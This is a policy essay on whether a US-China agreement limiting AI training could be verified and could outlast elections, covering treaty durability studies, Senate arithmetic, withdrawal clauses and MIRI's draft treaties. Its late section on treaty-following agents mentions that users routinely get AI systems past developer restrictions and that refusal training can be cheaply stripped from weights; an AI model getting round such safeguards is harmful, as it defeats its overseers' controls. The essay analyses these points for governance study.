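### Whether China would cheat

The usual American objection to an AI agreement is that China would sign it and secretly break it. China has no free press or independent courts, and its ruling party has great power over the companies that would have to comply. An engineer who revealed a hidden data centre there would take an enormous personal risk. American companies, by contrast, would face scrutiny from journalists, litigants, whistleblowers and congressional committees. If both countries signed the same limit without inspections, Americans would have good reason to fear that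 only the United States was keeping it.

The closest precedent is a promise Xi made to Barack Obama in September 2015. The two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies recorded fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word, and that December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers whom it linked to China's security ministry. Beijing denied the charges. American officials also accuse China, on disputed evidence, of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020.

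Both cases concern activities that are easy to hide. Investigators usually find an intrusion only afterwards and must then prove who ordered it. A very large training run is easier to find, at least with present methods. The 2015 pledge also had no inspections. Washington threatened sanctions shortly before Xi agreed to it, so a fairer inference is that China may keep a promise for as long as it fears being caught and penalised.

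That defence of an agreement weakens as China makes more of its own chips. American officials can partly track the chips Nvidia sells, but they know much less about those Chinese factories make for Chinese customers. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, and that it was probably many years behind. Inspectors would therefore do better to start counting chips before Chinese production grows.

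Verification would help far less with the pledge described after Shenzhen. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot easily establish whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that China's armed forces wanted to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless their governments had clearly defined which decisions humans must make. An army could then keep a human "involved" in every strike while software made the real decisions. American commanders would feel the same pressure, so this pledge is a poor test of whether China cheats.

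### Which doubts matter more

Doubts about Beijing are probably a greater obstacle to signing an AI limit than doubts about Washington. Senators would first ask how the United States would know that China was complying, as they asked in 1999 how it would detect small nuclear tests. An agreement without strong verification would be unlikely to get far enough for its durability over decades to matter.

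Doubts about Washington matter more than doubts about Beijing for keeping a limit in force over decades. Inspections can reduce the risk of secret cheating in both countries if both governments admit the inspectors, but they cannot reduce the risk that a new American president openly gives notice and leaves. A successor to Xi could also change course, and no Chinese court or legislature would stop him. But China has no regular elections that can put a party opposed to the agreement in power, and it has not reversed its position on AI as quickly as the United States did between November 2024 and February 2025.

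The two doubts also reinforce each other. American suspicion of China gives a president who wants to leave an agreement a respectable reason to do so, as Russian cheating did in 2019. Chinese suspicion of America encourages Beijing to keep spare computing capacity in case the agreement collapses. American intelligence agencies might mistake that precaution for cheating, and a president could then cite it as the "extraordinary event" when giving notice of withdrawal. Negotiators could ease both problems by agreeing in advance how much idle computing power each country may keep and where inspectors may look at it.

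## How long American agreements last and what leaving them costs

A foreign ministry weighing an American promise on AI would probably look first at what happened to earlier ones. Years in the table run to December 2026. A change of party means any transfer of the White House to the other party while the commitment was in effect, including the transfer to the president who ended the commitment.

| Commitment | Legal form | Senate vote | Years in effect | Changes of party | Who ended it, and the reason given |
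|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Article II treaty | 90 to 0 | 51 (since 1975) | 8 | Still in force |
| UN climate convention | Article II treaty | No opposition | 34 (from ratification in 1992 to exit in 2027) | 6 | Trump: irrelevant or contrary to American interests |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Statute for nine months, then presidential policy | None on a treaty | 34 (since 1992) | 6 | Still observed |
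| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | 93 to 5 | 31 (1988 to 2019) | 4 | Trump: Russian cheating and Chinese missiles |
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | Consented | 30 (1972 to 2002) | 4 | George W. Bush: missile threats from other states and from terrorists |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Article II treaty | 74 to 26 | 29 (since 1997) | 5 | Still in force |
| New START | Article II treaty | Consented | 15 (2011 to 2026) | 3 | Expired under Trump, who wanted a better agreement |
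| Paris Agreement | Sole executive agreement | None | 4, then 5 (2016 to 2020, 2021 to 2026) | 1 in each period | Trump, both times: unfair cost to the United States |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | None | Under 3 (2015 to 2018) | 1 | Trump: its limits would expire and it ignored missiles |
| Lima pledge on nuclear weapons and AI | Political commitment | None | 2 (since 2024) | 1 | Apparently still observed |
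| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | None | 1 (2023 to 2025) | 1 | Trump: no reason specific to AI |
| Test-ban treaty | Article II treaty, never ratified | 48 to 51 | 0 | None | The Senate: undetectable cheating and untested warheads |

Every treaty that the Senate approved stayed in effect through at least three changes of party, and the three that a president chose to leave had each lasted about 30 years or more. The Iran deal, both periods of Paris membership and Executive Order 14110 had no Senate approval, and all ended under the first president from the other party. But the test moratorium has lasted 34 years without a treaty, so Senate approval cannot fully explain why some commitments last. The moratorium and the Lima pledge probably survive because the United States would gain little by breaking them.

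Trump made every withdrawal in the table except the one from the ABM Treaty. His decisions alone are too little evidence to tell whether he is an unusual president or represents a lasting change in his party. The table overstates the risk that a typical successor would pose if he is unusual, but if the change is lasting, the 30-year lifespans are no longer a good guide to how long new agreements will survive.

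The table also makes American promises look more fragile than they are, because agreements that ended, such as the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal, get more attention than tax treaties that have worked for decades. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) counted 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties by all countries between 1945 and 2010 and only 572 unilateral withdrawals, or about one for every 130 ratifications. But many of those treaties required little, and a government that dislikes a treaty can stay in and ignore it.

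### Treaties and executive agreements compared

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) tests whether treaties outlast executive agreements. It covers all 7,966 American agreements reported in the State Department's list of agreements in force from 1982 to 2012. Article II treaties made up 5 per cent of them. A fifth of the agreements ended during that period, after an average of 7.3 years.

That average is a poor guide to how long agreements usually last, because four-fifths of them had not ended when the data stopped. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an agreement will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. In simplified form, his main model is h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βD), where h₀(t) is the risk for an executive agreement of age t, and D is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. β measures the difference between the two, and is negative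 if treaties are less likely to end.

Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement made in 1982 had a 15 per cent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. His typical case was a defence agreement with Mexico under Reagan. Treaties still lasted longer when he controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate, and when he dropped the shortest-lived tenth of the executive agreements in case those were the ones that presidents had made on their own authority.

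It is harder to tell whether the treaty form itself makes agreements last. The political scientist Lisa Martin thinks the difficulty of winning 67 Senate votes matters, because a president who did not intend to keep a promise would not go to the trouble. But presidents and senators may use the treaty form for agreements that already have lasting support and would have endured in any form.

Nyarko tested Martin's explanation by comparing presidents with weak Senate support, who have more difficulty getting a treaty approved, with those who had stronger support. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when Senate support was weak (β = −1.315) and about 31 per cent when it was stronger (β = −1.171). The difference is small, but in the direction Martin would expect. Nyarko calls the test preliminary because even the better-supported presidents needed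 votes from the other party.

A rival can take Senate approval as a good sign under either explanation, but American negotiators need to know which is right. If treaties last because they already had support, winning the last few votes with side deals would not make an unpopular AI limit durable.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko ignored how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. Under a food-aid law, the United States made four successive agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities as markets changed. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure even though the cooperation continued. In Koremenos's sample, which includes 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

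Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list also doesn't record why an agreement disappeared. The United States may have left, its partner may have left, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only an American exit is useful evidence about American reliability. Other agreements stay on the list even though nobody obeys them. The Biological Weapons Convention would have counted as durable while the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

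Planned endings must therefore account for part of the gap between 15 and 50 per cent, but nobody can say how much without knowing why each agreement ended. Most of the treaties in the data are also unlike an AI limit. Presidents used the treaty form for 94 per cent of extradition agreements but only 1 per cent of defence agreements. The data also exclude political commitments, the form that every AI understanding between Washington and Beijing has taken so far.

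Foreign governments have seldom insisted on a Senate vote. Swaine notes that in 2002 Russia wanted the Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads to be legally binding, but that the demand for a treaty came from American senators. China might likewise care more about what an AI agreement required than about its form in American law.

### What leaving costs

If leaving a treaty made other governments much less willing to deal with the United States, a president would have a strong reason to stay. Schmidt measured this effect by studying 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty. Schmidt used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change after an event. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the remaining members ratify 10 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state after it leaves, while countries outside the treaty ratify 2 per cent fewer. Schmidt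 would attribute the 8-point difference to the withdrawal.

Schmidt found that when a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour significantly. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention, and it extended to agreements on other subjects only when the treaty concerned security or economics.

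Schmidt's explanation is that governments learn mainly from promises broken to them. After the United States left the Iran deal, Iran's president said that it had destroyed mutual trust. Australia's prime minister, whose country was not a party, regretted the decision but said that Trump had long promised it. If this explanation is right, the American exits from the ABM and INF treaties should have had little effect on China's willingness to make agreements, because China belonged to neither. The exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement should have had more effect, because China belonged to both, as it would to an AI agreement.

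A loss of 7.9 per cent is about one new agreement in thirteen. This adds only modestly to the harm from breaking a promise (C in the first section), and it would hardly deter a president who expected a larger training run to secure a decisive lead over China. The average may also be wrong for the United States, because most governments can't easily avoid dealing with it. Schmidt's data stop in 2010, before Trump's exits, and exclude treaties between two countries.

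A treaty can continue after one member leaves. In Schmidt's later research, withdrawal pushed the remaining members to reform the treaty but hindered negotiations elsewhere. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Arias expects the Paris Agreement to continue without the United States and thinks a chain of departures is unlikely. An AI limit would probably be less resilient, because China would have little reason to keep restraining itself alone if the United States left. The agreement might then collapse before a later president could rejoin.

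Most governments insist on being able to leave the agreements they sign. Nyarko cites a random sample by Koremenos in which 70 per cent of agreements had withdrawal provisions. Researchers on environmental treaties have built on *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which examined such clauses. Peacock (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, reports that earlier theorists thought exit clauses could partly offset the temptation to free-ride, especially if the notice period was long. A state that fears having to carry the burden alone may be more willing to join if it can leave, and a long notice period protects it from a partner's sudden departure. But an exit clause that made China willing to sign would also give a later American president a lawful way to leave.

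### Elections and credibility

Scholars disagree about whether elections make a country's promises more credible or less. In 1994, James Fearon described "audience costs", the punishment presidents face at home when they back down in an international dispute. Martin applied the idea to senators, who have their own reputations to protect once they have publicly supported a treaty.

Foreign governments can also punish a leader who cheats on an agreement. In the model in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, they refuse to cooperate with that leader until he or she leaves office. Voters can restore cooperation by choosing someone else, and a leader who expects this has a reason not to cheat. The threat works best where voters can remove leaders easily. It is weak against an American president in a second term, who cannot run again. The penalty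 also ends when the leader leaves office, so a party may not fear it much if it expects its next candidate to win back foreign goodwill.

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined whether countries kept their military alliances when a new leader drew support from different domestic groups than the previous one. They concluded that such changes affected cooperation, but that democratic institutions moderated the effect. Leeds and Mattes (2022) explain why in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*. The way democracies choose leaders and make policy limits a new leader's reasons and opportunities to change course. Mattes discussed the United States in a September 2023 interview, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*.

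The political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Rachel Myrick are more pessimistic about polarised countries, arguing that every election there puts foreign commitments at risk. Polls cited in Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* fit their argument. In those polls, 73 per cent of Republicans supported leaving the INF Treaty, while 74 per cent of Democrats opposed it. The corresponding figures were 67 and 80 per cent for the Paris Agreement, and 51 and 84 per cent for the Iran deal. A president whose own voters favour leaving an agreement faces no audience cost among them and may even gain from leaving.

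The withdrawals may have caused some of that division. Arias finds that announcing a withdrawal mainly influences what the leader's supporters think. A president who championed an AI limit could perhaps win over his own party's voters in the same way. But if the other party's leaders attacked the limit, it would gain opponents too.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. They also identify a weakness in the standard theory of costly signals, which assumes that a state's intentions stay the same. A government can prove its sincerity by sending such a signal, but a rival learns much less from it about the officials who will replace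 that government.

Even if Mattes is right about American foreign policy in general, there is a stronger case that polarisation would threaten a commitment to limit AI. Unlike an alliance, an AI limit would be a promise to a rival. The institutions that slow other policy changes do little to slow withdrawal from an agreement, because in practice the president can withdraw without anyone's consent. And a ceiling on AI training could easily become an election issue, whereas most foreign policy attracts little public attention.

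Elections may still help negotiators reach an agreement. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018) models any deal made before an election as the starting point for bargaining afterwards. The prospect of a new government can make talks succeed or fail, depending on what each side wants. If Beijing expected a more hostile president, it might settle quickly with the current one so that later talks would start from an existing limit.

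### The arithmetic of permanence

If a pledge has the same chance p of surviving each four-year term, its chance of surviving n terms is pⁿ. The table below applies this to four illustrative values of p, two of which are loosely based on the evidence.

| Chance of surviving each term | After one term | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent | 82 per cent |
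| 94 per cent | 94 per cent | 73 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 17 per cent | 3 per cent |

The 98 per cent figure is roughly what Nyarko's estimate for treaties implies, since a 15 per cent chance of ending over 30 years is about 2 per cent a term. The 94 per cent figure comes from the six Senate-approved treaties in the first table. Presidents chose to leave three of them over a combined total of about 190 years in effect, or one every 63 years. Neither figure is a forecast for AI, because most of Nyarko's treaties covered routine matters and six well-known treaties are a tiny sample.

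The formula assumes the risk never changes, but a pledge that has lasted may be safer than a new one. Suppose half of all pledges are solid, with a 98 per cent chance of surviving each term, and half are fragile, with a 70 per cent chance, and nobody can tell them apart at signing. The average chance of surviving the first term is 84 per cent. If that rate stayed constant, 42 per cent of pledges would last 20 years. In fact 54 per cent would, because most of the fragile pledges fail early and leave mostly solid ones. A pledge that had lasted 20 years would then have about a 94 per cent chance of surviving the next term.

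A pledge itself can also become firmer over time, as the chemical weapons ban did when the United States destroyed its stocks. A pledge to limit AI could instead weaken if better methods made breaking the limit more rewarding each year. If a pledge had a 95 per cent chance of surviving its first four-year term, and that chance fell by five percentage points each term, it would have a 44 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 3 per cent chance of lasting 40.

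China would have to keep its side too. If the American pledge had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term, and the Chinese pledge had a 95 per cent chance independent of the American one, the chance that both would last 20 years would be only 46 per cent. The formula also assumes the same chance of survival in every term, but the commitments in the first table usually ended after the presidency changed parties, as it has in each of the last three elections.

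A pause that spans a single presidential term faces the risk only once, so on the same figures it would have a 90 or 70 per cent chance of lasting. If it began soon after an inauguration, the president who agreed to it might still be in office when it ended. Koremenos argues more generally that a fixed term can make a promise more credible when the future is hard to predict. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas because they could renegotiate them after a few years. The United States would probably not have joined a permanent cartel. Later agreements revised the quotas three times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent by 1983.

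AI is at least as unpredictable as the coffee trade, so her argument favours a pause. But the coffee agreements could end once prices had stabilised and the Cold War was over, while the danger from superintelligence might outlast any date negotiators chose, in which case they would need to renew the pause. Five consecutive four-year pauses would face about as many political risks as a 20-year pledge, and any of them could lapse if not renewed, as New START between the United States and Russia did.

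Finke warns that a known end date would also let developers who expected a limit to lapse spend its last years preparing for larger training runs, and would give lobbyists a target. Negotiators could instead tie the end of a pause to evidence that AI had become safe, but they would have few precedents. Finke examined eight treaties or treaty systems on weapons and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty.

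## A superintelligence treaty before the Senate and after the next election

The most detailed proposals call for limits that could last for decades, and so would have to survive more elections than a short pause. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. One is the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website and accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is presented as an illustration and acknowledges that it was written by people who are not well versed in international law. Both drafts are still detailed enough to consider whether the Senate would approve such a treaty and whether later presidents would keep it.

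### What the drafts would prohibit

Both drafts ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies to file a report. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring from an international body. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size could not easily break the ban. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, but people could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed limit, so the ban would rule out training runs as large as some that companies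 had already completed by 2025.

### Counting to 67

Democrats won control of the Senate on 3 November 2026. They had at least 54 seats the next day (Financial Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026), and later results raised the total to 56, including two senators who only caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). That leaves 44 Republicans (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). If all 56 voted for a treaty, it would still need votes from 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators.

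A treaty as strict as MIRI's would probably not win every Democrat. On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Donald Trump before his summit with Xi Jinping. They asked for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked for technical ways to check compliance and for Trump to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). A mutual pause is a much smaller request than a ban lasting decades, yet 30 members of the Democratic caucus did not sign the letter. The caucus's leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump at the time to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. That demand is compatible with the letter's, but it would make Beijing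 less willing to negotiate.

Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has come closer to MIRI's position. In mid-September he urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. He compared it to the missile treaty Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. Some of the new Democratic senators may be more cautious. Mary Peltola, for example, will represent Alaska, which Trump won by 13 points in 2024.

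Republicans have mostly described AI as a race that the United States has to win. In a speech to the United Nations in September, Trump rejected limiting AI development because he considers the technology crucial to American superiority, according to the Greek site Enikos (2026), which relayed a *Politico* report. Senator Steve Daines of Montana praised Trump's talks with Xi but said of the AI race that it was "very important that we continue to lead" (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*). In 2025, however, the Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing. But a senator can support testing for American companies and still oppose a treaty that holds the United States to the same limit as China.

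The Senate cannot negotiate a treaty or vote on one that the president has not submitted. Trump will be president until January 2029, and by then another third of the Senate will have been up for election, so the present count of 56 matters only if he changes his mind.

Opponents could find many of their arguments in MIRI's own work. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that it could create new routes to authoritarian power, though fewer than they expect continued development to create. They would accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. A senator who put the chance at one in ten thousand, or who expected China to cheat, could accept all their reasoning about treaties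 and still vote no. No experiment can settle that disagreement before somebody builds a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### What past votes suggest

The last major arms-control treaty the Senate approved was New START, which passed 71 to 26 in December 2010 with the support of thirteen Republicans. Nearly all of them have since left the Senate, and Susan Collins of Maine, one of the thirteen, lost her seat in November. New START also imposed far lighter obligations on the United States than MIRI's treaty would. It lowered the limits on weapons the country already had in abundance and did not restrict private companies.

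Two years later the Senate rejected a United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people by 61 votes to 38, five short of the required two-thirds of the 99 senators present. Supporters argued that the convention would require no change to American law, because Congress had passed similar protections in 1990. Opponents feared that a UN committee would interfere with American families, particularly those who homeschooled their children, although the committee could only make recommendations. If 38 senators voted against that convention, many more would object to an international agency that could stop an American company's training run.

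*The Ratification Premium* (2018), by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, argues that hawkish presidents win these votes more easily than dovish ones. A hawk is known to distrust the other side, so when he supports a treaty, people infer that it must be a good one. A dove's support is less persuasive because he might support almost any treaty. He therefore needs endorsements from sceptics, who can ask for something in return, often more money for defence. The "premium" in the title refers to the extra concessions a dove has to make.

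The Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty by 93 votes to 5. To win approval for New START, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, but Jon Kyl, the Republican who had bargained hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty. The contrast fits the theory but does not prove it, because senators had also become more partisan by 2010.

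If the theory is right, Trump could win Senate consent to an AI treaty more easily than a Democrat could. Few Republicans could accuse him of naivety for agreeing to stop the AI race, because he has said so often that the United States must win it. A Democratic president would probably have to win votes by offering concessions such as military exemptions, tighter chip controls or easier withdrawal. All of these would make the American promise less valuable to China.

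A hawkish president's advantage also seems to end once the Senate approves the treaty. Richard Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, but later Republican presidents withdrew from both.

### The route through both houses

A president who could not find 67 senators to approve a treaty might ask both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities instead. Under a 1961 arms control law, now 22 U.S.C. 2573, the government may take on an obligation that limits American forces or armaments in a militarily significant way only by treaty or with further legislation. Nixon used the legislative route in 1972 for a five-year freeze on missile launchers, which both houses approved by joint resolution.

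A president who tried to impose MIRI's limits without Congress would probably be breaking this law. Lawyers could dispute whether a private company's training run counts as an armament, but the limits would also bind the Defense Department, which wants better AI. The law covers only obligations, so it would not apply to a nonbinding joint statement.

Sixty senators can usually end debate on a bill. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, an agreement approved by a bill would need four Republican votes there, instead of the 11 a treaty would need. It would also need a majority in the House, which Democrats will control from January 2027. The disabilities convention, which got 61 votes, could have passed the Senate this way. The same bill could approve the agreement and make it a crime to exceed the training limit. China would then have a lasting statute to rely on instead of the evidence that 67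 votes provide.

Senators could amend such a bill, and China would then have to accept the changes or renegotiate. Republicans would also complain that the president was evading the Constitution's treaty clause. If they meant it, they might feel less bound by the agreement when they next won the White House, as they did with the Iran deal.

### Why a promise can weaken after it is made

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a rival might discount even a sincere American promise about powerful AI. The first, which they call the "type shift" problem, is that a state's intentions can change with its leaders. The second, the "power shift" problem, is that AI could make the United States so strong that penalties which deter it today would no longer matter. For example, a fine that seems enormous now might not deter a country whose economy had grown tenfold.

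In the first section's inequality, a president keeps a promise if V + C is at least T. Invented numbers can show how each problem affects it. Suppose the president who signs an AI treaty values mutual restraint at 60 (V), sees a gain of 50 from abandoning the treaty (T) and expects a penalty of 10 for doing so (C). This president keeps the promise, since 70 is more than 50. The next president thinks the danger is exaggerated and values restraint at only 20. V + C is now 30, less than the gain of 50, so the penalty would have to rise from 10 to 30 for the country to stay in the treaty. If better training methods then doubled the gain to 100, the penalty would have to be 80.

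Patell and Guest consider how the United States would use powerful AI after acquiring it. The power shift should be less of a problem for a ban on building such systems, because if the ban works, the United States never acquires the overwhelming advantage. The temptation to break the ban would still grow, because Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable as methods improve, and a president could expect even more from a training run above it. The type shift would affect a ban fully, because American voters can replace the president every four years.

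Sacrifices made at the start to show good faith would not reassure a careful rival. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive government would make them too, to keep its rivals calm until it was ready to act. A useful commitment device therefore has to change what a later president can do, or what that president would lose by breaking the commitment.

### Laws against withdrawal

Congress can try to forbid a president to leave a treaty, but the president may ignore it. In 2020, Trump's administration gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty without first waiting the four months that Congress had required. Biden criticised the decision as a candidate, but in 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin.

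The law on NATO is stronger. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving the alliance without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress, and it prohibited spending money on a withdrawal. Marco Rubio, one of the law's two main sponsors as a senator, is now secretary of state, and his department would normally deliver a notice of withdrawal.

The courts have never tested such a law. If a president defied a similar one for an AI treaty, a lawsuit could take years, and the country might be out of the treaty long before the case ended. The law might help more by making companies hesitate, since a company deciding whether to build for a giant training run would have to consider that a court might restore the ban before the run finished.

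Such a law also depends on Congress wanting to defend it. NATO had strong support in both parties in 2023. If an AI treaty lost bipartisan support, a majority that opposed it could repeal the law protecting it.

### Federal and state laws at home

A criminal statute would restrain companies more directly and would stay in force if the United States withdrew from the treaty, but a president could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the law on TikTok. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general sue companies that exceeded the limit, so that enforcement would not depend entirely on the Justice Department.

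U.S. states could also pass their own limits, which no president could cancel by withdrawing from a treaty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, passed a law that year requiring them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it did not limit the size of any model.

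State limits would be easier to escape than a federal limit. A company could train its model in another state, and Congress could pass a law overriding the state laws. Courts have also struck down state laws that interfered with the federal government's foreign policy, so a president who had left the treaty might ask them to strike down the state AI limits.

States would also be less able to uphold an AI treaty after a federal withdrawal than they were to uphold the Paris Agreement. When Trump announced the first American withdrawal from Paris in 2017, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed an alliance to keep pursuing its goals. Emissions cuts by half the states are useful even if the other half make none, but if only half the states banned large training runs, one company in the other half could still build the system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

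### Notice periods and the loss of hardware

The draft treaty on the MIRI book's website requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, three times what Finke recommends with outsiders in mind. The notice period is meant to allow time to make sure that a departing state cannot build superintelligence.

Neither notice period would guarantee American voters an election before withdrawal took effect. If a president gave notice on inauguration day in January 2029, the United States could leave by late May under Finke's terms and by January 2030 under MIRI's, both before the next congressional elections. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice and could not end for about 14 years. Two years' notice would usually let voters choose a new Congress before withdrawal took effect, but guaranteeing them a presidential election would require almost four years.

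Finke avoids some of the problem by proposing a five-year agreement rather than a permanent one. During that time, a new organisation would work out how to tell when the limits could safely be relaxed. If the members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. One president could oversee most of the first term, but whoever was president five years later would decide on renewal and could leave simply by withholding agreement.

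If the United States had destroyed its largest clusters, a later president who left the treaty could not immediately start a large training run. Replacing the chips would probably take longer than building a new data centre, especially if inspectors had also closed or limited chip factories. The knowledge of how to design chips and train models would remain, so destroying the clusters would only delay such a run. The length of the delay would depend on how much manufacturing the treaty had left in place.

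Patell and Guest suggest a less wasteful method, similar to escrow in a house sale. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely for permitted work. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the chips could stay there indefinitely, a president would gain nothing by waiting for their return, as one might with a deposit due back on a fixed date. This would raise C without relying on angry voters or foreign opinion.

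A powerful United States might use force to take back the chips held abroad, though the host country could try to destroy them first. The number held abroad would also have to grow with American industry, or the threat of losing them would stop mattering. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today.

### Inspections and chips that enforce the limit

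Inspections reduce the need for trust in a more limited way. If inspectors watched every large data centre, Chinese officials would not have to rely on an American president's assurance that no company was exceeding the limit. They would also get early warning if a president who had given notice of withdrawal allowed a training run to start before the notice period ended. The United States would find it harder to use a false accusation as a pretext, because both governments would have the same records. But once the United States had lawfully left the treaty, a president could send the inspectors home.

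Special chips might greatly reduce what a president would gain by leaving the treaty. Engineers have proposed hardware that would block prohibited work, or would run only while other governments supplied a digital key. If China held one of the keys, it could halt American data centres after an American withdrawal. Research cited by Patell and Guest suggests that the technology could take several years to develop.

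The treaty would also need the approval of the Senate, which in 1997 refused to let inspectors send chemical samples abroad. Senators would probably be much less willing to let Beijing switch off computers in Texas. They could also object that China could use that power to threaten the United States during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

### AI systems built to obey treaties

Another proposal is to build the commitment into AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, that would follow their government's instructions except when doing so would violate a chosen treaty. The article presents this as a way for states to make commitments that are carried out automatically. If a defence ministry secretly ordered such an agent to prepare a prohibited training run, for example, the agent would refuse. As laboratories hand more of their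 research to AI agents, these refusals could become a real obstacle to cheating.

The article covers agents that governments deploy and excludes those of private companies, which do most American AI training. The technology is also unreliable, since users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to forbid. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. A rival would have to confirm that an agent had the safeguard and that nobody had since removed it. The safeguard would also have to pass to every later model the agent helped to build.

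Even an agent that followed a treaty perfectly would do little to prevent open withdrawal, because it would also follow the treaty's exit clause. Once a president had given notice and waited the required time, the agent would have no reason to refuse.

Treaty-following agents are also hard to reconcile with MIRI's case for a treaty. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence because it believes nobody knows how to give an advanced AI system reliable goals. If engineers could make powerful systems, and generations of their successors, obey a treaty, they would have solved much of the problem that made the treaty necessary. Such agents are therefore most plausible as a check on cheating with systems well below superintelligence.

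### An exit clause that disarms the state that leaves

MIRI's most ambitious answer to the risk that a later president withdraws is in Article XV of its *If Anyone Builds It* treaty. The article begins conventionally, with unlimited duration and a supreme-interests clause. But during the 12 months' notice, the departing state must help an international agency certify that it will be unable to build superintelligence or any other system above the treaty's limits. It must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under agency-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the remaining members can still take "protective actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

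MIRI's exit clause would be far better for China than the one in the ABM Treaty, which let a president leave and build the defences the treaty had banned. If a president complied with MIRI's clause when leaving, the country would end up with less computing power than if it had stayed, so T would be close to zero. The clause would also help with the type shift, because even a later president who cared nothing about the danger would gain little by leaving.

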